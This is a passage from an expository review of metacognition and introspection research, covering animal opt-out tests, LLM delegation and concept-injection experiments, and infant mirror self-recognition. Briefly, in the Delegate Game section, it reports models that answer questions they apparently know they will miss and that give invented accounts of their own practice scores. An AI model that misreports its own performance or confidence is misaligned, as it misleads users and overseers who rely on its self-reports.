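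Researchers disagree about whether the question is settled. Smith and colleagues see a strong consensus that some animals share part of human metacognition. They argue that if simple learning explained the results, species would differ less than they do. Jozefowiez writes in *Metacognition in animals* that pigeons apparently fail tests that monkeys, dolphins and rats pass. Crystal doubts that announcing a consensus helps, and notes that a species may fail only because nobody has yet found the right test for it.

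### Handing a question to a teammate

In the Delegate Game, Ackerman's opt-out test for language models, a model can hand a question to a teammate. Ackerman tested 17 models, released between early 2024 and August 2025. Each model first answered all the questions alone, which takes the place of the forced test. The four question sets covered difficult science and obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

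The game began with a record of 50 practice questions. The record included the model's own answers and showed which questions the teammate had got right, but in the standard version it did not show which ones the model had got right. To decide about new questions, the model then needed some idea of both its teammate's ability and its own.

To control for questions that look difficult for anyone, Ackerman measured several signs of difficulty:

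- the subject or topic, and the type of answer
- people's ratings of how hard the science questions were
- the length of the question, and its share of characters that are not letters
- for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer

Ackerman then calculated a partial correlation between whether the model had been right on its own and whether it kept the question, controlling for the signs of difficulty. It would be 1 if the model kept exactly the questions it could answer, and 0 if its choices had no further connection with its knowledge. The highest value for any model on any question set was about 0.3, so whether the model had been right explains at most about 9% (0.3 squared) of the remaining variation in its choices. Many models did better than chance on some question sets, but few did so on all four.

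Correctness is a harsh standard because a model can be confident and wrong, in which case keeping the question is reasonable. Ackerman's second measure is entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and high when it spreads it out:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i. If four options each have a probability of 25%, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. The partial correlation between a model's entropy when it answered alone and its later choice to answer or delegate reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Ackerman could calculate this only for multiple-choice questions, and only for models whose token probabilities were available.

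A correlation with entropy is open to the same objection as the animal results, and the response-strength model comes close to describing how a language model chooses. At its last step, a language model gives a probability to A, B, C, D and the token for delegating. Suppose delegating always gets 30%. On an easy question the four answers might get 64%, 2%, 2% and 2%, so the model answers. On a hard one they might get 22%, 18%, 16% and 14%, so it delegates. It delegates at the right time, but only because the remaining 70% is spread so evenly that no answer gets more than 30%.

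Ackerman tested for this with a version in which the model first outputs only whether it will answer, and sees the question again if it will, so the answers no longer compete with the choice to delegate. Models generally still delegated more when their entropy had been high, but the effect was smaller, so competition between tokens probably explains only part of it. Carruthers could still argue that a weak tendency to answer leads to delegating without the model representing that weakness. Ruling that out would require evidence about what happens inside the model.

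Signs of difficulty often influenced the models at least as much as their own uncertainty did. Nearly 30% of the signs that reliably predicted delegation were misleading. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, though they had done better than average on those. Only Sonnet 3.5 ever made its team more accurate than the better player alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

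### How reluctance can hide an ability

Nearly all the models delegated more when the teammate was better, but some, most of all GPT-5, rarely delegated even to a teammate who had got every practice question right. Ackerman tested four OpenAI models on two question sets in two formats and found a significant bias towards answering in all but one case. This suggests that post-training affects how readily a model delegates. An assistant whose developers rewarded it for answering might detect which questions it can't answer correctly but still attempt them.

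Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and can identify all 40 that it will get wrong. The table shows how the ordinary correlation between being right and keeping the question changes with the number of questions the model delegates.

| Delegated, all of them questions it would get wrong | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.17 |

In every row, the model chooses the right questions to delegate. Yet when it delegates only two, its correlation is lower than the best results in Ackerman's study. A low correlation can therefore mean either poor self-knowledge or just reluctance to delegate, so the delegation rate should appear next to it.

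An experimenter can reduce the problem by having the model choose exactly 20 of 50 questions to delegate. Raising the penalty for mistakes may also help, as Goldsmith and Koriat found with people. Where token probabilities are available, the experimenter can also detect changes too small to alter the model's choice. For example, a model that never delegates may still give delegating a probability of 5% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones.

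Some models have the opposite bias. Grok 3 answered a question about the date of a video game update and gave its answer a probability of 74%. It later passed the question to a teammate who had got 5 of 50 practice questions right, but added the date it would have given, which matched its original answer.

The models' explanations for their choices were no better as evidence. Opus 4.1 sometimes wrote that it had got 22% of the practice questions right, and sometimes 64%, although nobody had told it its score. It once wrote that it wasn't confident it knew an answer and decided to answer anyway.

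### Avoiding an answer it cannot see

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model has to replace an earlier answer that it cannot see and that the experimenter calls wrong. To do so on purpose, it has to work out what it would have said. Ackerman scores the game like this:

score = (change rate − neutral change rate) ÷ (100% − neutral change rate)

The neutral rate comes from the version with the "lost in transmission" message. If a model changes 44% of its answers in the game and 20% after the neutral prompt, its score is (44 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20), or 0.30, which means it made 30% of the additional changes that were possible. The best models scored about half of what a perfect self-model would.

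A model might also change more answers by choosing at random, by choosing something implausible, or by becoming more erratic. Ackerman tested each possibility in the multiple-choice games:

- Random choice would bring accuracy down to chance. On questions they had first got wrong, nearly all the models did better than chance.
- A model that worked out its first answer and avoided it should often move to its second choice. Most models did, but for some Ackerman couldn't rule out that they were picking implausible answers.
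- A more erratic model would spread its probability more widely than before. Several did, including Grok 3 and Qwen 3.

Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 passed all these checks on both kinds of question. GPT-4o Mini is a small model, so size alone doesn't explain the result. Ackerman suspects that OpenAI's post-training contributed to it.

These checks don't address the possibility that a model reading "Your answer was incorrect" infers that the question has a tempting wrong answer and avoids whatever looks most obvious. It would then often move to its second choice without using its earlier answer. To test for this, an experimenter could tell the model that *somebody else's* hidden answer was wrong. If the model avoids its own earlier answer just as often, the score is not evidence of self-knowledge.

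If a model can predict its own answers, its uncertainty should have little effect on how often it changes them. Even a model that couldn't identify its earlier answer and chose at random among four options would pick a different one 75% of the time. All the models changed their answers much less often than that. They also changed more often when they had been unsure, so they apparently tended to keep their confident answers even after being told those were wrong.

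### What a stated percentage adds

Ackerman also tried the much easier method of asking models how confident they were, offering ranges from below 5% to above 90%, and compared the replies with their choices in the Delegate Game. Stated confidence depended more than those choices did on how difficult the question looked. In most cases it also tracked entropy less closely than the model's probability of answering in the game did. The game is therefore a better measure of the model's own uncertainty, though other factors also affect its results.

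A simpler game, in which the model could pass or answer, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong, gave broadly similar results. But the model's choices in that game were more closely related to its estimate of how many people would know the answer. Adding a teammate seems to help a little.

Studies of stated confidence often report calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. But a model that states 70% confidence in every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, even though it can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In an opt-out test, it would decline questions at random. A model can also be good at choosing which questions to decline but poorly calibrated.

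*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure from research on people that tries to separate this ability from both general confidence and skill at the task. The statistic d′ measures how well someone distinguishes the possible answers. Meta-d′ is the value of d′ that would produce the observed link between confidence and correctness if confidence were based on all the information used to answer. If d′ is 1.5 and meta-d′ is 0.9, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.6, so the confidence ratings reflect only part of that information. A model that is always reluctant to express doubt would not necessarily get a low ratio, so the ratio is a useful addition to an opt-out test.

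The newest model Ackerman tested, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, so these figures don't show how the best current systems perform. Newer findings are mixed. A survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues finds that some studies report reflective behaviour resembling metacognition, while others conclude that models are far from giving useful confidence judgments. The survey also cites evidence that reasoning can make reasoning models more confident in a mistake. In Ackerman's 2026 game of hidden objects, the weaker models gave better answers about their own knowledge, which is another reason not to assume that metacognition improves along with other abilities.

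### Which animal controls the games have

| Control | Delegate Game | Second Chance Game |
|---|---|---|
| Forced and chosen answers | The model first answers everything alone, but in a different prompt | Not applicable, since every answer is forced |
| Choice before the test | No, the model has read the question | Not applicable |
| No feedback on the subject's own answers | Yes, in the standard version | No, and the feedback may be false |
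| More than one task | Four question sets | Four question sets |
| The experimenter controls what the subject knows | No | No |

The different prompt matters because nearly 30% of the answers models chose to give in the Delegate Game differed from the ones they had given outside it. Some apparent mistakes in delegating may be correct decisions about an answer that has since changed. Asking the forced questions within the game, as Hampton did with monkeys, would make the comparison fairer.

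An experimenter could also follow Hampton's order of events by telling the model only the topic of the next question, such as a particular footballer's career. The model would choose before it saw the question, so neither the question's length nor competition between the answers could affect the choice.

The most useful addition would be to control what the model knows. Animal researchers can do this by leaving out the picture the animal would have to remember. Hampton (2009), in *Converging evidence or multiple mechanisms?*, recommends this method because the experimenter can then be sure what the subject knows. With open-weight models, researchers could train two copies of the same model on short biographies of 400 invented people. One copy would learn the birthplaces of the first 200 and the jobs of the others, and the second copy would learn the reverse. Both would see every name equally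 often. Researchers would then use the Delegate Game to ask both copies where each person was born. Each question would look equally difficult to both copies, and each name would be equally familiar, so if each copy kept mainly the questions it had learned to answer, neither could be relying on how difficult the question looked or how familiar the name was.

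## Changing a model's internal state and checking its report

An experimenter who can read a model's activations can also change them while the model is working, then ask it what happened. Because the experimenter knows exactly what changed, they can check the model's report against it. Researchers can rarely do this with animals, or even with people. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, points out that nobody can set a particular representation in a person's head and ask about it, so psychologists have to influence representations indirectly, through what the person sees or hears.

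Changing a model's activations is a little like marking an animal for the mirror test. Gallup knew where the dye was, but his chimpanzees could find it only with a mirror. Similarly, the text a model reads contains no clue to the change, and runs without a change serve as the sham mark. But dye on a chimpanzee's brow doesn't alter its brain, whereas the activations are part of the computation that produces the model's report. Changing them can therefore put words into the report directly, without the model detecting the change. Most of the controls in this kind of experiment exist because of this difference.

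### Injecting a concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published the best-known version in 2025, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The method, concept injection, goes like this:

1. The experimenter gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer, just before the reply begins. Subtracting the average recording for other words leaves a list of numbers, called a vector, that roughly stands for bread.
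2. In a new conversation, the experimenter explains that it is possible to inject "thoughts" into the model's network, and that this will happen in half of the trials.
3. While the model reads the question and writes its answer, software adds the vector to the activations at that layer:

 new activations = old activations + strength × vector

4. The question is whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The experimenter asks the same question in runs with no injection.

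Lindsey injected 50 concepts, one at a time, into several Claude models. Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. To succeed, a model had to report a thought before mentioning the concept, name the concept correctly and write coherently. None of the standard Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 runs without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

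The model mostly failed to notice weak injections, and strong ones overwhelmed it. In one run with the concept of the ocean injected, Opus denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Naming the right concept is therefore not enough to show that a model has detected an injection. A model that starts a sentence with "I am thinking about" may end it with "love" only because the injection makes that word more likely.

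The yes-or-no question is meant to avoid this, because there is no obvious reason why a vector for love would produce the word "yes". The vector might still do so by making the model generally more agreeable, so Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. Lindsey also invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the concept without claiming an injection. The model still succeeded in 18% of 50 runs.

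But the explanation of the experiment matters a lot. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

In another of Lindsey's experiments, a model reads a sentence and is asked what word comes to mind, but the experimenter fills in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it meant to say that word, Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. Lindsey then injected the "bread" vector while the model was reading the sentence, before the word appeared. Opus accepted the word as its own more often and gave an invented reason for having said it. Injecting an unrelated concept had less effect, and injecting "bread" after the word had appeared did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to use some trace of what it had been about to say. This is better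 evidence that it recognises its own output than if it had relied on the role label, because the trace comes from the model's own processing.

### Two requirements for introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel, May 2026) sets a higher standard. The model must have privileged access, and its report must come from a second-order representation of its own processing, such as "my answer was a guess".

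Privileged access alone is a weak requirement. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. Working inside the model, this rule would detect many injections, but it would only be reacting to a threshold, as a fuse does. Carruthers raises a similar objection to the animal studies.

Some experiments do not meet even the first requirement. In 2025 Li Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and labelled each one according to a measurement of Llama's activations. After seeing some labelled examples, the model could predict the labels of new sentences. It could have done this by judging the sentences, without reading its activations, because the researchers had built the measurement to track whether a sentence described something wrong. When Singh and colleagues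 built the measurement from shuffled moral labels, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

Ji-An's group had also used measurements that were not based on morality. For these, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input tokens' representations as they were before the model processed them. The classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

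They got the same result with an experiment on conflicting beliefs, in which a model reads, for example, that the capital of France is Rome, and has to predict how strongly its activations favour each city. Classifiers that received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", matched or beat the models. This shows that the answers can largely be predicted without looking inside the model, so the experiment does not work as a test of privileged access. It does not show that the models are bad at the task, because the classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from 30.

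### A prompt that imitates an injection

Concept injection meets the first requirement by design, because the text is the same with and without the injection. But "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd here" are true in the same runs. Singh and colleagues separated these two claims by adding a third kind of run, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept such as sushi and must bring it up constantly, but the activations are left unaltered.

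Suppose a model reports an injection in 70 of 100 injected runs and in none of 100 untouched runs. It is right in 170 of 200 runs, or 85%. Suppose it also reports an injection in 65 of 100 prompted runs. Its reports then correctly distinguish injected from prompted runs in 70 + 35 = 105 of 200 runs, or 52.5%, barely better than chance. The table lists this invented example alongside some of the real results, with the last column calculated the same way.

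| Model | Untouched runs called injections | Injected runs called injections | Prompted runs called injections | Accuracy, injected against prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0% | 70% | 65% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, two possible answers | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two possible answers | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, three possible answers | 11.7% | 40.2% | 17.3% | 61% |

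In a prompted run, the model has just read that it is obsessed with sushi. If it can only answer "injection" or "nothing", it is quite reasonable for it to answer "injection". Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B was then near chance in the main version, and Qwen 3 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. The last row of the table comes from a second wording, with which Llama 70B did somewhat better.

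The three-answer version has its own weakness, because a model can recognise a prompted run without introspection, just by reading the instruction. With the second wording, Llama 70B still classified 55% of the prompted runs as untouched. If a model overlooks a page of text about its obsession with sushi, it is having trouble with the task, so its confusion is weaker evidence about its access to its own states. A model that reads its prompt more reliably might notice that something was odd, find no strange instruction, and conclude by elimination that the experimenter had injected a thought. Singh and colleagues accept that passing their test would not establish a second-order representation. They also do not conclude that models cannot introspect, only that success in the original experiment does not show that they can.

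### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, think some of the detection is real but separate from the ability to name the injected concept. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open-weight models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections but named at most 13.9% of the concepts correctly. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. These percentages exclude incoherent replies. There were no false alarms, but Qwen had only 30 runs without an injection, so its actual false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%.

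When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" about three quarters of the time. Its other wrong answers also tended to be common, pleasant, concrete things, whatever the injected concept was. If the model had partial access to the concept, its wrong answers would probably be near misses, such as "sea" for "river".

Timing supports the same interpretation. Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its reply, while correct ones appeared about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it almost as often, but for injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. So Qwen seems to detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, and a continuing injection gradually pushes the guess towards the right word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett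 and Wilson's account, in which people notice that something has affected them and make up the rest.

Their controls also show that much of the detection may be suggestibility. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where the model said yes more often about itself. Even there, at one setting, Qwen claimed in 29% of runs to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the main question more often than to either of these, so some detection remains after allowing for suggestibility, but the headline detection rate overstates introspection.

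Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found a matching division inside Gemma 3 27B. Soon after the injection, some components respond to the disturbance and suppress later components that would otherwise produce the model's default answer, "no". Different concepts set off different early components, but these act on the same later ones. Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in even later layers.

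The group, which includes Lindsey, also tested whether the model detects injections only because some vectors push it towards answering "yes". If so, reversing a vector that works should stop it from working. They took pairs of concepts that the model detected fairly often and injected the difference between the two vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported an injection for both directions. A single "yes" direction cannot explain that, though it may account for some of the other successes.

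A model may detect a change in its internal state but be reluctant to report it, much as reluctance hid self-knowledge in models that would not delegate. Post-training often teaches models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%.

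### Does detecting an anomaly count?

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues reject the idea that introspection and anomaly detection are mutually exclusive. They count noticing an internal change as introspective if the model's report depends on the change, that dependence runs inside the model, and the report is not a direct translation of the change into words.

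The models see ten labelled words and have to say which one the experimenter has injected a concept into, or answer "none". Only the first token counts, so a model cannot work out the answer by reading its own reply. Three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right word in 44 to 66% of runs on average, compared with 10% for picking a word at random. When nothing was injected, they answered "none" in 63 to 89% of runs on average. Results varied a lot around these averages. For example, with the digits in shuffled order, LLaMA answered "none" to only 13% of the prompts without an injection.

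Zou and colleagues traced the model's answer to attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Thirty-two "gate" heads influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer help determine which position it names. When the researchers replaced the gate heads' values with those from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" much more often, even if the router heads still had the location. When the gate values came from an injection at one word and the router values from an injection at another, the models named the router's word in 38 to 40% of runs and the gate's word in 3 to 5%. Changing a few components therefore changes the report in a predictable way, as it did with the edits that stopped models from recognising messages in their own role.

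This is good evidence that the report is not a direct translation of the disturbance, but it does not show a second-order representation in Singh's sense. For example, a burglar alarm can have one circuit that controls whether it rings and another that shows the room number, though neither represents the alarm's own workings.

To test the objection that the models detect any irregularity, Zou and colleagues injected random vectors of the same size. The models then found the right word in at most 7% of runs, and reported a change about as often as in runs without an injection. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers had searched the vocabulary for the 300 concepts that each model located best and had tuned the layer and strength to suit concept vectors, but did neither for random vectors. Ferrara also observes that two changes of the same size can do different amounts of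 damage. In a second control, Zou and colleagues put the concept word itself into the list without an injection, and the models rarely picked it. But an extra word in a list of miscellaneous words is not strange, so this control does not test what Singh's prompt about sushi tests.

Locating an injection may also be fairly easy. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences had received an injection into its activations. The model was right 89.6% of the time when the injection was in the first layer and four times as large as a typical activation. A simple probe that read the activations at the point where the model answers was right 99.1% of the time. Even in untrained networks with random weights, a probe found the right sentence in 31.5% of runs with very strong injections, against 11.5% with none. Because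 injections leave traces that are so easy to detect, success at this task is weak evidence that a model could report on, say, its reasons for an answer.

Even when an alteration leaves a detectable trace inside a model, the model may not report it. Ferrara altered various internal components of eight open-weight models and found that none could distinguish altered runs from sham runs better than chance. Yet a probe detected the alteration 75% of the time in one of these models and 95.8% of the time in another. In one small Qwen model, the yes-or-no answer never varied, but the model's confidence in that answer tended to be lower when Ferrara had altered something.

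Zou and colleagues chose the concepts, layer and strength that worked best, which probably helps explain why their models succeeded and Ferrara's failed. Model size does not explain the difference, because both groups used small models. A detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many settings the researchers tried to get it.

Singh and colleagues would like to see stronger evidence, in which a model uses the signal for something besides answering the question, such as deciding when to be cautious. An opt-out test could provide such evidence. An experimenter would find one disturbance that makes a model worse at sums and another, equally noticeable, that does not. Before seeing each sum, the model would choose whether to hand it over. If it handed over more sums under the harmful disturbance, it would be using information about its own state, not just reacting to something odd.

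### Telling a thought from a sight

Psychologists call the ability to tell real events from imagined ones reality monitoring. People use it to work out whether they locked the door or only thought about it. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in six vision-language models in November 2026. Each model had to say what it saw in a picture, whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was.

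In 34.7% of runs with a plain grey picture, Gemma 3 27B detected the injected thought, named it correctly and did not claim to see it. It gave three false alarms in 972 runs. As a control, the researchers repeated the same injections but asked only for the first word that came to mind. The model named the concept 3.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% under equally strict scoring when asked about injected thoughts. So the injection was not merely making the model say the word, an explanation that many earlier results do not rule out. None of the other models that could follow the control prompt did better on the question about injected thoughts than on the control.

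When the picture contained an unrelated object, Gemma's success rate fell from 34.7% to 2.7%, and its rate of detecting any injection at all fell from 44.7% to 15.3%. Doubling the strength of the injection made the model falsely claim to see the injected object more often, in 51% of runs instead of 22.7%. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected a concept where the model processes the image, it described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra.

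Gemma also mistook pictures for injected thoughts. With a slightly different prompt, it reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects, though nothing had been injected. Given a picture of a dog, for example, it reported the thought "loyalty". Singh's finding that ordinary input can produce reports of an injection therefore extends to pictures. The result also means that a low false-alarm rate holds only for the prompt wording that produced it. The effect of a visible object may matter more in practice, because most injection experiments give the model almost nothing else to process, while a model doing real work has other input, as Gemma did with the pictures.

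### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

Researchers can also test for privileged access without changing a model's activations. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict how it would behave in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from examples. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggests that it had information the second lacked.

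Singh and colleagues describe a simpler way to get this result, one that Binder's group had already recognised. A model asked whether its answer to a sum would be even can work out the sum and look at the last digit. The outsider can't predict the first model's answer by doing the same sum if the two models would give different answers. The first model then has privileged access, but it gets this just by doing the task, without representing anything about how it does it.

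Siyuan Song and colleagues raised a different objection in 2025. According to Lindsey, they found that models predict one another better the more alike they are. A model is most similar to itself, and once they accounted for similarity, they found no further advantage for self-prediction. The outsider in such an experiment should therefore be as similar to the model as possible, for instance a copy with slightly different training. In a second paper, Song's group proposed that a self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. This rule is meant to compare self-reports with methods that take little computation, such as the classifiers that needed only "France" and "Rome".

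Singh and colleagues consider a 2025 study by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o to make choices, such as which flat to buy, for 100 invented people. Each person gave different weights to five features. The researchers set these weights at random and never stated them in the training examples. They then asked the model, in a separate conversation, how much each feature counted. Its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights that actually drove its choices. Without this training, GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of about zero with those weights, so common sense about flats did not help it guess them.

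Someone who saw only the question could not have given those answers, but someone who watched the model make enough choices could have, since the researchers measured the weights that way. The model's access is therefore privileged only compared with that of an outsider who sees one conversation. Training may also have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model later looked up without observing itself choose. Still, the model held accurate information about its own behaviour that nobody had told it in words, and it used that information to answer. That information is a self-model by the definition used here, even if the model never examined a decision while making it.

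## Tracing when an ability appears

Plunkett's team knew when GPT-4o had learned its preferences about flats because they had trained it to have them. For most abilities, nobody knows when a model acquired them or whether they appeared suddenly or gradually. The timing is evidence about what the ability is. A model that tracks beliefs only after it can track plain facts may be building the first skill on the second, but if it tracks beliefs first, it has probably found a shortcut. Developmental psychologists have asked such questions about children for decades and found that the same change can look sudden or gradual depending on the test.

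### Infants at the mirror

In *Mirror self‐image reactions before age two*, Amsterdam (1972) observed 88 infants aged 3 to 24 months and described a sequence of reactions. From about 6 to 12 months, infants treated their reflection as a playmate. In the second year, many became wary of it and turned away. Embarrassment and self-admiration began at 14 months, and recognition came last, at 20 to 24 months. Later researchers have disagreed about whether the playmate and withdrawal phases are real.

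Lewis and Brooks-Gunn (1979), in *Individual Differences in the Expression of Self Recognition*, give results for three age groups on several tests.

| Age in months | Noticed the rouge on their nose | Played with a live video of themselves | Imitated a recording of themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 | 0% | 30% | 3% |
| 15–18 | 25% | 82% | 35% |
| 21–24 | 75% | 100% | 50% |

At 15 to 18 months, the share of infants who seem to recognize themselves is 25%, 35% or 82%, depending on the measure. Playing with a live video requires only noticing that the picture moves when the child does, which probably explains why infants do this earliest. Rates for the rouge test also differ between studies. *Mirror-image responses and the development of self-recognition during the first two years* reports recognition in 52% of infants aged 19 to 24 months, compared with 65% in Amsterdam's oldest group.

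Pass rates like these usually compare different children at different ages. To see how individual children change, *Variability in the early development of visual self-recognition* (Courage, Edison and Howe, 2004) tested ten toddlers every two weeks between 15 and 23 months, and tested other children of the same ages only once. Performance seemed to improve abruptly with age among the children tested once, but in the ten toddlers recognition emerged gradually and was inconsistent from session to session before it became stable.

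Edison's master's thesis, *The Development of Visual Self-Recognition in Infancy*, uses the same design and gives more detail. In the group tested once, which had 90 children, ten for each month of age, the pass rate rose sharply between 16 and 17 months. The ten retested toddlers first passed at 17.1 months on average, but didn't pass three times in a row until 19.1 months. One boy touched the mark at 15.5 months, but only stared at his reflection or looked embarrassed between 16.5 and 18.5 months. He passed consistently from 19 months.

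Staring is hard to score. Of the ten 18-month-olds who were tested only once, six touched the mark, but counting those who only stared would raise the pass rate from 60% to 90%. Some of the children who stared may have recognised themselves but not known what to do about the mark. In 1996, Jens Asendorpf and colleagues had children wipe a spot off a doll's nose before the test. This more than halved the number of unclear cases and lowered the typical age of passing from 18 months to 17.

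Edison also concluded that repeated testing made the ten toddlers pass earlier. One comparison behind this is unfair because it sets the age at which a toddler first passed in many attempts against the age at which 75% of the other children passed in their only attempt. A toddler with a 30% chance of touching the mark at each visit has a 66% chance of doing so at least once in three visits, even without learning anything. But the retested toddlers also passed more often at each age, so practice may have helped. They took the tests at home and the others took them in a laboratory, which could also have made a difference.

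### What an average hides

If ten children each switch overnight from always failing a test to always passing it, one child a month, the group's pass rate rises by ten percentage points a month. A graph of that rate shows gradual learning, even though each child changed suddenly. The psychologist William Estes warned about this in 1956. Baker, Leslie and colleagues (2016) recount in *Bayesian change-point analysis reveals developmental change in a classic theory of mind* that the learning curves of laboratory animals rose smoothly on average, while individual animals changed suddenly.

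A group can also appear to jump when its members change slowly. The average of slow curves is itself slow, so the jump must come from something else, such as small samples, wide gaps between the ages or a strict pass mark. The Edison study tested ten children at each month of age. If the true pass rate were 50% at two neighbouring ages, the older group would still have at least four more passes about 6% of the time by chance, and nine age groups allow eight such comparisons. The spurt at 17 months may be real, but ten children a month are too few to establish it.

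Baker and colleagues repeatedly tested 52 children on false-belief tasks between the ages of three and five. They analysed each child's record separately to see whether and when the child's success rate changed. The patterns varied widely, and the researchers found "scarce support for sudden changes in competence". They also describe an earlier study in which 21 preschoolers took such tests monthly for six months. The group improved steadily, but nine of the children began to pass and then failed again.

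A statement such as "80% of five-year-olds pass" could mean that four in five children always pass, or that every child passes 80% of the time.

### The age trend for false beliefs

Wellman and colleagues give the most comprehensive figures for false-belief tasks. At 30 months, children answer wrongly more than 80% of the time. At 44 months they are right half the time, and each further year multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.94. The odds are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one, so they rise from 1 at 44 months to 2.94 at 56 months, when about 75% of answers are right (2.94 ÷ 3.94).

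Up to 41 months, children do significantly worse than chance. They tend to say that Maxi will look where the chocolate really is, whereas if they were guessing, they would be right half the time. From 48 months, they do significantly better than chance. Between those ages, a group could score 50% because the children are guessing, or because some are always wrong and others are always right.

Children also do better when somebody in the story moves the object to trick the character. Their odds of answering correctly are 1.9 times as high, about the same gain as seven months of age. But this and most other changes to the task help younger and older children about equally, so they don't change how fast children improve with age. The age at which children seem to understand false beliefs therefore depends on the test much more than the improvement with age does.

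### Rochat's levels

*Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life* (Rochat, 2003) arranges findings about infants and preschoolers into a single sequence, starting at level 0, which means no self-awareness.

| Level | What someone at this level does with a mirror | Approximate age |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Confusion | Takes the reflection for part of the surroundings | – |
| 1. Differentiation | Registers that the image moves exactly as its own body does | From birth |
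| 2. Situation | Explores how the image relates to its own body | From 2 months |
| 3. Identification | Touches the mark on its own body | From 18 months |
| 4. Permanence | Also recognises itself in old pictures and films | 3–4 years |
| 5. Self-consciousness | Considers how it looks to other people | 4–5 years |

The ages for the lowest levels come from tests without mirrors. The evidence for level 1 is that newborns turn towards a finger touching their cheek more than towards their own hand. The evidence for level 4 comes largely from experiments by Povinelli, who put stickers on children's heads and showed them video of themselves. Three-year-olds reached for the sticker when the video was live, but not when it was three minutes old. One of them said the girl on the screen was Jennifer, her own name, and then asked why she was wearing "my shirt".

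Because each level has its own kind of test, the order may partly reflect how hard the tests are. Level 4 includes recognising oneself in pictures, and 70% of Edison's 22-month-olds picked out their own photograph from three, more than a year before Rochat's age for that level. (A child had to be right in two of three trials, so 26% would pass by guessing. Only 20% of the 18- and 21-month-olds passed, which is no evidence of recognition at all.)

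The boundary below level 3 is also uncertain. Rochat notes that at five or six months, infants look longer at a video of another baby than at one of themselves when both babies wear the same clothes, but he attributes this to familiarity with their own faces. Bahrick, Moss and Fadil (1996), in *Development of visual self recognition in infancy*, mention researchers who think this perceptual kind of self-knowledge differs only in degree from the conceptual kind.

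Rochat compares the levels to the layers of an onion, because later ones are added without replacing earlier ones. Adults keep moving between them. Someone absorbed in a film may briefly be at level 0. A tennis player who starts to think about her backhand has moved up a few levels, and usually hits it worse as a result.

### All or nothing across species

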